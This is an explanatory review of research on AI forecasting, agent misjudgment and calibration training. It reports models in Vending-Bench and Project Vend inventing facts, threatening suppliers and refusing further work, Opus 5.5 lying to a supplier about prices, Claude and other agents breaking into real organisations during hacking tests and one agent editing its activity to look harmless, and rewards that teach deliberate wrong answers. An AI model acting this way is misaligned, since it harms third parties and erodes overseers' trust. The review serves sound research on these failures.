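Someone making a plan may want to ask a model which facts could change its advice, to check those facts first. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can answer this question in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* They define a crux as a factual question on which a model's repeated forecasts disagree and whose answer could have changed the conclusion.

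Researchers collected many forecasts for each of 15 Metaculus questions and 59 college basketball games. One program compared the forecasts in pairs to find the actual cruxes. Separately, a model that hadn't seen the forecasts predicted what the cruxes would be. For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, one predicted crux was whether free throws would be decisive. One of the actual cruxes was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

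The researchers then mixed the predicted and real cruxes and shuffled the labels at random. The original lists overlapped less than the shuffled ones, which the paper describes as doing "worse than a random shuffle". This shows that the two lists differed in kind, not that the predictions were worse than random guesses. If the lists had been of the same kind, shuffling would have made no difference on average. The lists may have differed partly because the predictions were general while the real cruxes were specific.

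Most of the models were small. On the Metaculus questions, the model predicting what would change the forecasts saw only the question, while the forecasts drew on web searches. The basketball games are a fairer test because the same model read the same scouting reports for both tasks, and its predictions still didn't match what changed its forecasts. A user who asks a model what could change its mind may therefore get a reasonable-sounding list that omits the facts its forecasts depend on. Reber and colleagues recommend running the forecast many times and comparing the results, which takes more computation. But this finds only the points on which the forecasts differ, so it would miss an assumption they all share, such as that a bridge is open.

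### Forecasts below 5%

The most direct check on how models treat rare events would be a calibration table for low-probability forecasts. If a model gave 1,000 events a 1% chance each and 30 of them happened, it would be underestimating how often unlikely events occur. Overall tournament scores can't show this because they average over all the questions, and a contest with 99 questions includes too few unlikely events to tell.

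ForecastBench has much of the data needed to test how well language models forecast unlikely events. It includes over 3,000 resolved market questions, half of them with a price close to 0% or 100%, and its baseline models answer many questions both with and without seeing the price. A researcher could take the forecasts below 5% that were made without the price and count how often the events happened. Comparing them with forecasts made with the price would show how much of the models' accuracy on rare events comes from the market price.

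## Agents that misread the situation they are in

An agent has to act on its beliefs, whereas a forecaster can state a probability and wait for the result. One wrong belief can therefore spoil hours of an agent's work. Suppose a dispatcher wrongly believes that a bridge is open. She blames traffic when the first van comes back late and the driver when the second does. By noon she has sent five vans towards the closed bridge, because she found a plausible explanation for each delay.

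### From surprise to revision

To catch her mistake, the dispatcher needs a definite expectation, such as the van reaching customer B by eleven. She then has to find out when it arrived, notice the difference, and work out which of her beliefs the delay counts against and how strongly. Only then can she sensibly decide whether to carry on, ask somebody or stop sending vans.

An agent can fail at each step. It may never check the result, or may check only once and too early. It may notice a surprise and explain it away, or jump to a far-fetched explanation when an ordinary one would be enough. It may also reach the right conclusion but continue as before.

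Explaining surprises away is hard to detect because each excuse can be reasonable. Suppose the bridge has a 2% chance of being closed, and a closure makes a van six times as likely to be late. After one late van, the chance of a closure rises to 11%. If the delays are otherwise independent, it is 42% after two late vans and 82% after three. A dispatcher who puts each delay down to traffic and then forgets it never goes above 11%. But 11% is the right answer if all she knows is that one van was late, so she would pass a calibration test made of separate questions.

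### Goods that arrive in the afternoon

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) has language models run a simulated vending machine business. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the location. It finds wholesalers with a search engine, orders goods by email, and tells a second program, which stands in for a worker on site, to stock the machine, set prices and collect cash. Each job is simple, but a run can last 2,000 messages. The agent sees only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, though it can keep notes.

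The score is the agent's net worth at the end, including unsold stock. Each model had five runs, and one person played once for comparison.

| | Average net worth | Lowest net worth | Average units sold | Fewest units sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 0 |
| Human | $844 | $844 | 344 | 344 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 | 0 |
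| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 108 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned far more than the person on average, but in its shortest run it never stocked the machine. The failure began on the morning of an order's expected delivery date, which the model had received by email. The model treated the goods as already in storage and told the second program to load them. The goods were not due until later that day, so the program reported an error.

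The model concluded that the system had failed, although waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. It wrongly believed that the business would be shut down after ten days without sales, when the actual condition was ten days of unpaid fees. It looked for a support team that didn't exist, wrote to imaginary executives and announced that the business had closed. When the $2 daily fee kept coming out of its account, it reported a crime to the FBI. It then said the business was "dead" and refused to do any more work, by which time the business had lost $24.

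The model noticed the first surprise but treated the whole system as suspect, when it should first have questioned its own assumption about when the goods would arrive. It then took even an ordinary fee as further proof that something was badly wrong.

Other models made the same first mistake. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, checked its storage once, before the goods arrived, and decided that the supplier had cheated it. It sent the supplier daily threats and eventually demanded payment of $30,926.50 within one second.

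Backlund and Petersson doubt that memory limits explain these failures. Across nine models, the day a model's memory filled up was only weakly correlated (0.17) with the day it stopped selling. This is evidence against the idea that a growing history confuses the models. It doesn't rule out forgetting, because the oldest messages are removed once the memory is full, and they may contain facts the model still needs.

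Some runs recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure at message 245. More than 800 messages later, it reread an email and noticed that it was dated after its attempt to stock the machine. It tried again and made some sales. Sonnet also had a useful habit of asking the second program what it had done, whereas most models gave an instruction and didn't follow up. But Haiku asked often too and sold almost nothing, so asking is not enough if the model misunderstands the answer.

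### The same business in 2026

Those models are now old. *Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, the company that Backlund and Petersson founded, runs for a full simulated year and adds more problems. Suppliers may cheat, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end. GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of $15,515 (± $1,074), a ± figure too small for any of its runs to have ended near zero. Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182. The best models tend to work at a steady rate all year with no sign of getting worse.

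Newer models don't always earn more. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol made $14,428, second to Astra, but Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than Opus 5, and Claude Fable 5.1 made $5,422. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, four times Astra's result, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, though no person has achieved this in the test.

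A high balance doesn't show how well a model handles surprises, because it could also come from hard bargaining. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark, makes the general point that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. Reports of particular runs are more informative. In one run from the first months of the new test, GPT-5.1 paid a supplier before receiving its order details, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* quotes Andon Labs' explanation that the model had "too much trust in its environment and its suppliers".

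Andon Labs still finds that models misremember prices "all the time", but these false beliefs now seem less likely to grow into a collapse. The company's main complaint about the latest models is dishonesty. Opus 5.5, for instance, multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. This serious fault differs from misremembering, because the model had to keep track of the true prices to produce the false ones.

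### A shop with real customers

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers on Slack, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money. The model sold metal cubes for less than they cost, and for a time told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

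On 31 March, the model referred to a conversation with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs about restocking. When an employee replied that no such person worked there, the model threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address. The next morning, it promised to deliver goods while wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After staff pointed out that a language model can't wear clothes, the model sent a series of alarmed emails to Anthropic's security team.

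The model used April Fool's Day to explain its confusion. Its notes recorded a meeting, which never happened, where security staff told it that somebody had modified it to think it was human as an April Fool's joke. It gave this explanation to its customers and went back to work. It had replaced one false story with another, although its behaviour alone would have suggested that it had found its mistake. Anthropic doesn't know what set off the episode, but the model's instructions may have contributed by describing its messages as email when they went through Slack.

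Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, in which most of the loss-making weeks disappeared. One of the most effective changes was requiring the model to look up prices and delivery times before quoting them, which makes it check even when it has noticed nothing unusual. Adding another AI agent as chief executive helped much less. It approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused, and Anthropic observes that it shared many of the blind spots of the agent running the shop because both ran on the same model.

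The improved shop was still easy to mislead. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, an employee claimed without evidence that his whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir". The shopkeeper announced that a colleague called Mihir was now the actual chief executive. In another case, both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January. They hadn't suspected a problem, but they cancelled it at once when someone told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

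The better results can't be attributed entirely to the newer models, because Anthropic changed the tools and instructions at the same time, and its staff grew tired of pressing for discounts. Success in a simulation also doesn't guarantee success in a real shop. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which relays a report by the news site SFGATE, describes a shop that had no customers and was losing money fast, though it may simply have stocked things nobody wanted.

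### Tests that reached real systems

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a more dangerous kind of misreading. Claude models were taking part in hacking exercises with fictional targets and had been told that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company providing the tests. In six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed, the models broke into the systems of three real organisations without authorisation.

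According to Anthropic, the models at first mistook the real systems for parts of the exercise. They differed in how they responded to signs that this was wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, but it didn't stop in any of them. In two runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Early on, Claude Mythos 5 considered whether it was on the real internet, and reasoned that if it was, its plan would be a real attack and "NOT okay". But it did not recognise that the security certificates it saw were genuine, and it took the date, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged. A model whose training text ends before the current year may find that year suspicious. It never reconsidered its conclusion, and it treated later activity by outside systems as scripted.

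An unreleased research model also assumed that its targets were simulated. It later found that a machine it had broken into belonged to an account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped without anyone telling it to.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in late July. Its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, including attempts to deceive them. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, and found no resulting harm.

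AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose. The misconfiguration was in some of the task prompts, which led agents to believe, wrongly, that they couldn't solve the exercise within its intended limits. However, agents also acted this way in some runs with correct instructions. AISI can't say when the agents understood that their actions were real, or how far they believed the scenario was fictional, and describes the evidence so far as mixed.

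### Mistaken belief, indifference or bad set-up

Anthropic's tests were clearly set up badly. The models were told something false and given no limits on where to look for the solution. A realistic target was also little warning, because hacking exercises often include realistic details. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. It has an interest in that conclusion, but it also says Mythos 5's conduct fell short of ideal whatever the model believed.

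What an agent does after discovering the truth can help show whether it was mistaken or indifferent. The research model stopped, so a mistaken belief explains much of its earlier behavior. Opus 4.7 continued, which looks like indifference. Anthropic's explanation is that it assumed the real system was a permitted target. If so, it knew the system was real but was mistaken about what it was allowed to do. However, it had no good evidence of permission, and an agent that cared whether it had permission would have stopped to check.

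Mythos 5's mistaken belief that it was in a simulation doesn't fully excuse its actions. If it had been 95% sure of this, continuing would have been worthwhile only if the harm from a real attack was less than 19 times the benefit of finishing the exercise. Completing one more exercise has very little benefit, so a 5% doubt should have been enough to stop it.

The AISI case is harder to judge. When somebody publicly challenged one agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. This suggests indifference if the agent thought the person was real. But an agent that took the person for a character in the exercise might have done the same, just as a player might bluff in a game.

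We also can't tell from the small number of bad runs how often agents notice that something is wrong, since many of the other runs may have given them no reason for suspicion. The best evidence that agents can notice comes from the research model, the newest of Anthropic's three, which stopped only after it had scanned about 9,000 targets and broken into one company's application. Anthropic says this response is consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warns that three separate incidents aren't a controlled comparison.

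## Training with rewards for honest confidence and abstention

In May 2025, researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. He and three colleagues use this example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to argue that models guess because developers train and test them in ways that reward guessing. If so, different rewards should produce models that express uncertainty instead of guessing, and several groups have tried training models this way.

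### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday is right one time in 365, so a model that guesses on 1,000 such questions scores, on average, nearly three points more than one that always answers "I don't know". If each guess instead has a 40% chance of being right, the average gain is 400 points.

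Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including *Humanity's Last Exam*, and found that nine score answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting ignorance. In the tenth, a language model grades each reply from 1 to 10, and its instructions may still lead it to score "I don't know" below a reply with some made-up facts.

Tests affect models indirectly, because developers keep the training methods that raise scores, but training with verifiable rewards affects them directly, since it usually awards points in the same way tests do. Song and colleagues measured a drop in refusals after such training, called the hallucination tax, as we would expect from this argument.

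The argument explains why models answer, but not why they sound so sure. A model that gave a date and said it was only 1% confident would score the same as one that gave only the date. The overconfidence probably has other causes, such as human raters who prefer confident replies, or training text in which people state birthdays without hedging.

### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose that a test should state a confidence threshold, *t*, and subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" still earns zero. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is

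*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

This is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*, so answering pays only above the threshold.

With a threshold of 75%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper mistakenly gives it as 2, which corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.) If a model has an 80% chance of being right, answering earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so it should answer. With a 70% chance, the average is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should abstain. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, as in AA-Omniscience, and a threshold of 90% gives a penalty of 9.

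Some tests for people, including older versions of the American SAT, have penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to do the same and to state the confidence threshold in each question. A single model can then adjust and do well whether the penalty is high or low. Without that information, a cautious model does best when the penalty is high and a bold one when it is low.

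Changing how tests are scored may not change how models behave elsewhere. A model could learn to be careful when the prompt mentions a penalty but still guess when asked for something like travel advice, where no confidence threshold is given. Kalai and colleagues mainly argue that better training will be hard to get adopted while nearly every leading test penalizes models for admitting uncertainty. That is a good reason to change the tests, but it doesn't show that changing them would be enough.

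They also acknowledge several limits. A biography with one wrong date counts as an error, just like one that is wrong throughout. If somebody asks about phones and means landlines, a grader who sees only the question and the reply can't tell that an answer about mobiles is useless. The ideal penalty would depend on how much harm a mistake does, which varies from user to user.

A penalty also applies only to answers that the test marks wrong, so it would not train a model to ask about the bridge in the delivery puzzle, whatever the threshold.

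### Rewarding confidence as well as correctness

If a model can only answer or abstain, its user learns little about how confident it is. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) train models to state both an answer and a confidence, *q*, using a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The reward is one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the stated confidence. It is therefore 1 − (1 − *q*)² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one.

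If the answer's true chance of being right is *p*, the expected reward is

*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The last term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so the model maximizes its expected reward by stating its true probability of being right. The expected reward is then *p*², which rises with *p*, so the model should also give the answer most likely to be right.

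Suppose a model is choosing between an answer with a 60% chance of being correct and another with a 30% chance. It earns an average reward of 0.36 if it gives the first answer and states 60% confidence, and 0.09 if it gives the second and states 30%. If it gives the first but claims 95% confidence, the average reward falls to 0.36 − 0.35² ≈ 0.24.

The point for correctness is essential. Without it, the honest 60% answer would lose 0.24 points on average (*p*(1 − *p*), with *p* = 0.6), while a model could avoid all losses by giving an obviously wrong answer, such as "banana", to every question with 0% confidence.

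A logarithmic penalty can cause the same problem even with the point for correctness. Suppose the reward adds ln *q* for a right answer and ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, then earns 0.5 + ln 0.5 = −0.19 on average. "Banana" with a confidence of 0% earns 0 + ln 1 = 0, so the answer that is certain to be wrong earns more. The logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule, which guarantees only that honest confidence is best for a given answer, not that the best answer earns the most. Damani and colleagues prove that other proper scoring rules also work if their penalties have an upper limit and correctness counts for enough.

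### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set whose answers depend on facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. These included both relevant paragraphs for a third of the questions, one for another third, and neither for the rest, so the model often lacked a key fact. The table compares results on HotpotQA with averages for six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

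| | Right, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Right, other sets | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 0.53 | 53% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63% | 0.37 | 54% | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a second model that rates the answers | 63% | 0.07 | 54% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62% | 0.03 | 56% | 0.21 |

After the model was trained only for correctness, its calibration error equaled its share of wrong answers (37% on HotpotQA and 46% elsewhere), as if it had assigned full confidence to nearly every answer. Its confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.50).

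RLCR raised this to 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 elsewhere, so the model's confidence became moderately informative. But most of the improvement in Brier score on HotpotQA, from 0.37 to 0.21, came from matching the model's average confidence to its accuracy. A model with RLCR's accuracy could have reached 0.235 by stating 62% confidence every time.

The reward also improved calibration much more than instructions did. When Damani and colleagues asked the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty first, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's ECE was 0.09 even when they told it to skip that analysis.

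On the other sets of questions, RLCR's calibration error was seven times its error on HotpotQA. This was still about half the model's error on those sets before training, whereas training with the reward for correctness had increased that error. The RLCR model also sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers, so its probabilities added up to more than 100%, like those of the man in the Dutch book example who gave both rain and no rain a 60% probability.

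Training on 15,000 mathematics problems gave similar results. RLCR's calibration error was 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 on other subjects, compared with 0.26 and 0.49 when training rewarded only correctness. One version was first trained on 500 examples of another model, DeepSeek-R1, discussing its uncertainty. This reduced the error on other subjects to 0.18, but accuracy on them was 44%, compared with 51% for plain RLCR. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends this kind of reward by also using the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

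### Rewards that pay for giving up

Damani and colleagues tried some reward functions that could in theory encourage deliberate wrong answers, but they found no clear cases of this. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, did find some when they compared a range of reward functions on three models with roughly 2 to 4 billion weights. The next table shows the expected reward under three of these functions for an answer with an honestly stated confidence. A deliberate wrong answer with 0% confidence gets zero under all three, so it scores better than an honest attempt wherever the table shows a negative figure.

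| Chance of being right | Correctness minus squared error (RLCR) | Correctness minus twice the squared error | Correctness with logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Giving up has a higher expected reward than answering when the chance of being correct is below 50% in the third column, and below about 65% in the last. The smaller Qwen model behaved much as expected from these thresholds. The table below shows its accuracy on the version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs and on the easier part of DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems.

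| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 43% | 21% | 53% |
| RLCR | 63% | 42% | 20% | 51% |
| Twice the squared error | 53% | 23% | 10% | 0% |
| Logarithmic penalty | 20% | 6% | 2% | 0% |
| Squared error alone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the logarithmic penalty, the model kept about a third of its right answers to easy HotpotQA questions but only a tenth of those to hard ones. It abstained most often on the questions it was least likely to get right. The same reward did almost no harm on the original HotpotQA, where no paragraphs were missing, so a reward that encourages bad behaviour doesn't always produce it.

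By the end of training, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. This is honest, and a user who needs to avoid mistakes might prefer it. But 65% became the point at which the model should stop trying as a side effect of the formula, not because anyone chose it.

Tan and colleagues also prove that RLCR is closely related to the penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose. If a model could enter a separate test for every threshold between 0 and 100%, each with its own penalty, stating 70% confidence would enter it for all the tests with thresholds below 70%. When the test at threshold *t* has a weight of 2(1 − *t*), so that the tests with the largest penalties count least, the total score over all the tests equals the RLCR reward. Changing the weights can make a model lean towards overconfidence or underconfidence, which could be useful if one kind of mistake does more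 harm than the other.

### Letting the user choose the threshold

Someone looking up a dog's prednisone dose needs a model to be more confident before it answers than someone writing a pub quiz does. Ideally, each could state a confidence target in the prompt and the same model would adjust. An earlier attempt to train this behavior failed because the model made about as many mistakes whatever the target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, October 2026) traces the failure to an ordinary step in the training procedure.

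The usual procedure takes a group of attempts at the same question and subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. It then divides by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. The result determines how much training raises or lowers the probability of each attempt.

Suppose three of four attempts are right and one is wrong. With a target of 50%, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and −1. After the subtraction and division, they become 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73. With a target of 90%, the wrong answer loses 9 points instead of 1, so the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and −9. These become the same four values, so the division removes the difference between the two targets. The difference can remain in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, but such groups were rare.

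He and colleagues removed the division, which exposed a second problem. The penalty for a wrong answer is 99 points at a target of 99%, and penalties that large can outweigh what the model learns from lower targets. The team therefore gradually scaled down the rewards for high targets during training. By the end, a target of 90% gave 0.1 points for a right answer and −0.9 for a wrong one. The ratio is still 1 to 9, so the confidence level at which the model should answer doesn't change.

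The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion parameters on 30,000 mathematics and HotpotQA questions, and tested them on eight benchmarks. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the smaller model went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to about 49%, and the share of its answers that were correct rose from about 68% to 81%. With the earlier method, both figures stayed nearly constant.

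The model therefore responds to the target but doesn't meet the highest one. When a user asks for 90%, its answers are right about 81% of the time on average. With the higher target, wrong answers fell from roughly 26% of all questions to 10%, and right answers fell from 55% to 41%. It removed slightly more wrong answers than right ones, which is worthwhile if a mistake does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good.

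### A safe alternative to trying

Instead of making a risky attempt, an agent may be able to undo its changes or pass the job to someone else. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, by Daman Arora and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, gives such a fallback a reward of *c*, between 0 for an error and 1 for success. This creates the same incentive as giving the fallback 0 and penalizing errors by *c*/(1 − *c*), because subtracting *c* from every reward and dividing by 1 − *c* turns the first scheme into the second. In both, an attempt has a higher expected reward than the fallback only if its chance of success is above *c*.

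However, standard training often failed to teach this. Arora and colleagues built mazes in which a small network could try to reach a distant goal or walk to a safe square nearby. When *c* was 0.4, the network soon went to the safe square every time, and when *c* was 0.1, it almost never did.

The network starts out bad at mazes, so the safe square is the better choice at first. But if it keeps choosing that square, it rarely attempts the maze and so has little chance to improve. Something similar may explain why Tan and colleagues' model stopped attempting DeepMath problems altogether, including ones it could have learned to solve.

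Arora and colleagues avoid the trap by using logarithms. Their method maximizes

(1 − *c*) × ln(chance of success) + *c* × ln(1 − chance of error).

Raising the chance of success from 1% to 2% counts as much as raising it from 40% to 80%, because both double it. Training therefore still strongly favors continued attempts by a network that hardly ever succeeds.

A drawback of the new formula is that the model should still guess occasionally when its chance of success is below *c*, though it should always try when its chance is above *c*. Suppose *c* is 0.8 and an attempt at a certain problem would succeed 20% of the time. The best policy under the original rewards is never to attempt it, but under the new formula it is to attempt it a quarter of the time.

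The method worked well on AIME, a mathematics competition. A model trained only for success gave wrong answers 79.1% of the time. A model trained with the method and told to be careful did so 8.9% of the time, and its success rate was only 3.1 percentage points lower. If the first model attempted every problem, it got about 21% right, and the careful model answered about a quarter of the problems and got two-thirds of those right.

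The models' written reasoning also changed. On one problem, a model trained only for success wrote, "Given the time constraints, I'll guess 1." A model trained with the new method wrote that it wasn't confident of solving a problem, then replied "I don't know". In the computer game Minesweeper, where a wrong move ends the game, the training reduced errors and increased successes.

These tasks all have a fallback known to be safe. In open situations, choosing the fallback can be as hard as the task. If the dispatcher keeps every van in the depot because she isn't sure about the roads, none will be sent to the closed bridge, but customer B may run out of stock.

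### Stopping when a fact is missing

A model can also give a bad answer because it keeps reasoning after it has found that a question lacks necessary information. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, by Polina Tsvilodub and colleagues, compares people with reasoning models. In the study, 83 people judged whether questions had a definite answer, then either solved them or explained what was missing. They spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, whereas the models tended to write more on the unanswerable ones. The models also abstained less reliably than the people did.

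The models needed at most about a quarter of their written reasoning to identify the missing information. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore designed a reward that scores the correctness of the final reply and penalizes reasoning beyond that point. They used it to train several models with about 4 billion weights and one with 8 billion. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, reasoning became 44% shorter, and the models kept their ability to answer ordinary questions.

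About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, a much higher share than most users' questions are likely to be. The training and test questions were different but came from the same two benchmarks, so the results provide little evidence about unfamiliar kinds of gaps. The people in the study also had help, because they saw examples of answerable and unanswerable questions before they started.

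### Whether the training carries over

All these methods adjust a model that has already been trained. Researchers at KAIST, a university in South Korea, have tried to prevent overconfidence from the start by training a new network on random noise before training it on real data. They tested this on image classifiers, so it is unclear whether it would help a language model.

Whichever method developers use, they can train a model only on questions whose answers they can check. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (September 2026), Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer study what models learn from such questions and how much of it applies elsewhere. They trained ten open models, most with 3 to 9 billion weights, to predict, before answering, their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine or arithmetic.

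Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics left out of the training. Yax and colleagues then checked what the stated confidence was measuring.

They compared it with accuracy and consistency. Accuracy here is the probability a model gives to the right option. Consistency is how concentrated its probabilities are, regardless of which option gets the most. It is 1 if the model puts everything on one option and 0 if it spreads its probability evenly. A model that gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three has an accuracy of 1% but a consistency of 0.88.

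On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training ones, confidence followed accuracy. For one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medicine, where the test covered different specialties from the training data, the model's confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It was often highly confident on medical questions where it reliably chose the same wrong answer.

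Yax and colleagues found the same thing when they tested models across subjects. After training on arithmetic, the models' confidence tracked their accuracy on arithmetic, but tracked their consistency on science and medicine. Across more than 38,000 test questions, the further a question was from the training questions, the more closely confidence matched consistency rather than accuracy. The models learned to match their confidence to consistency early in training, and this carried over to new subjects. They learned to match it to accuracy later, and only for questions like those they had practised on.

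A likely explanation is that a model can detect how much its answers to any question vary, but needs examples marked right or wrong to learn where it tends to make mistakes. People may have the same limitation. Yax and colleagues cite an experiment on human perception in which people's confidence matched the consistency of their judgements more closely than their accuracy.

The study is limited because its models were small, answered without written reasoning, and learned by direct correction instead of reinforcement learning. RLCR models reason about their doubts before stating their confidence, and might learn something more general. Damani and colleagues' results don't settle whether they do, because an overall calibration score can improve on new subjects even if the model is only reporting how divided it is between possible answers.

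If the finding holds for larger models, confidence training would help in open situations when a missing fact leaves the model with several possible answers. For example, a question might ask how many words Julie says in 45 minutes without giving her speaking rate. Training could teach a model that considers several rates to report low confidence, but a model that always assumes the same rate will still report high confidence. The same would be true of a model that remembers only the old version of a fact that has changed since its training.

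A record of past mistakes can correct a model's overconfidence only where new questions resemble the old ones, as is also true of relabelling its percentages. When a new disease reaches a hospital, the model may diagnose every case as the same familiar illness, and its confidence would stay high until the hospital had recorded enough of its mistakes.

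## Training for situations that cannot be specified in advance

A delivery planner trained in a simulated city practises only on the problems its designers thought of, which may not include a film crew blocking a street. Rewarding the planner for reporting its confidence accurately would teach it how often it is wrong in the simulation, but it may be wrong more or less often in a real city.

Lehman and colleagues argue that the world keeps producing events nobody could have foreseen, and that the mathematics of reinforcement learning, the general method of training by reward, leaves them out. They want agents that "succeed or at least fail gracefully" when such events happen, but argue that intensive training within this framework can make an agent worse at coping with them. They also doubt that a neural network's ability to generalise will compensate.

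Even someone who agrees with Friedman about probabilities would find it hard to deny that the world produces events nobody could have specified in advance. This step of the argument needs less defence than the others. Lehman and colleagues quote Kay and King's example of the wheel. Nobody could have given a probability to its invention beforehand, because anyone able to describe the invention would already have made it.

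### What reinforcement learning takes for granted

In the standard formalism, called a Markov decision process, an agent observes the state of its environment, acts, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The rules for this never change. Training searches for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected value of

*G* = *R*₁ + *γR*₂ + *γ*²*R*₃ + …

where each *R* is a reward and *γ*, the discount factor, is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If *γ* is 0.99 and the agent makes one decision a minute, a loss of £1 million a thousand minutes from now counts as about £43. An agent trained this way is almost indifferent to a disaster tomorrow. The problem is smaller for many language models, because a verifiable reward usually comes once, for the finished answer, and needn't be discounted.

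The formalism also treats each episode, such as one delivery round, as separate from the rest. Every simulated morning starts with undamaged vans, so a planner that saves two minutes by sending them over potholes would score better each time, even though the real company would soon have to pay for new suspension.

Training a policy to maximise average reward also doesn't account for the risk that many copies of it will fail at once. Suppose a company runs 300 vans on the same planner, and each has a 1% chance of failing on a given morning. If the failures are independent, about three vans fail on a typical day. If they all have the same cause, such as an unusual kind of fog, all 300 fail together about one day in a hundred. Both cases average three failures a day, so they receive the same average reward.

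Some researchers have loosened these assumptions by adding random noise to what the agent observes. Others use meta-learning, which trains an agent on a range of tasks so that it learns to adapt. But someone still has to choose the noise or the range of tasks. Lehman and colleagues point out that an agent can perform perfectly at meta-learning by identifying which familiar task it faces and repeating a solution it already knows. Similarly, adding random errors to the reported traffic speeds wouldn't prepare the planner for a film crew.

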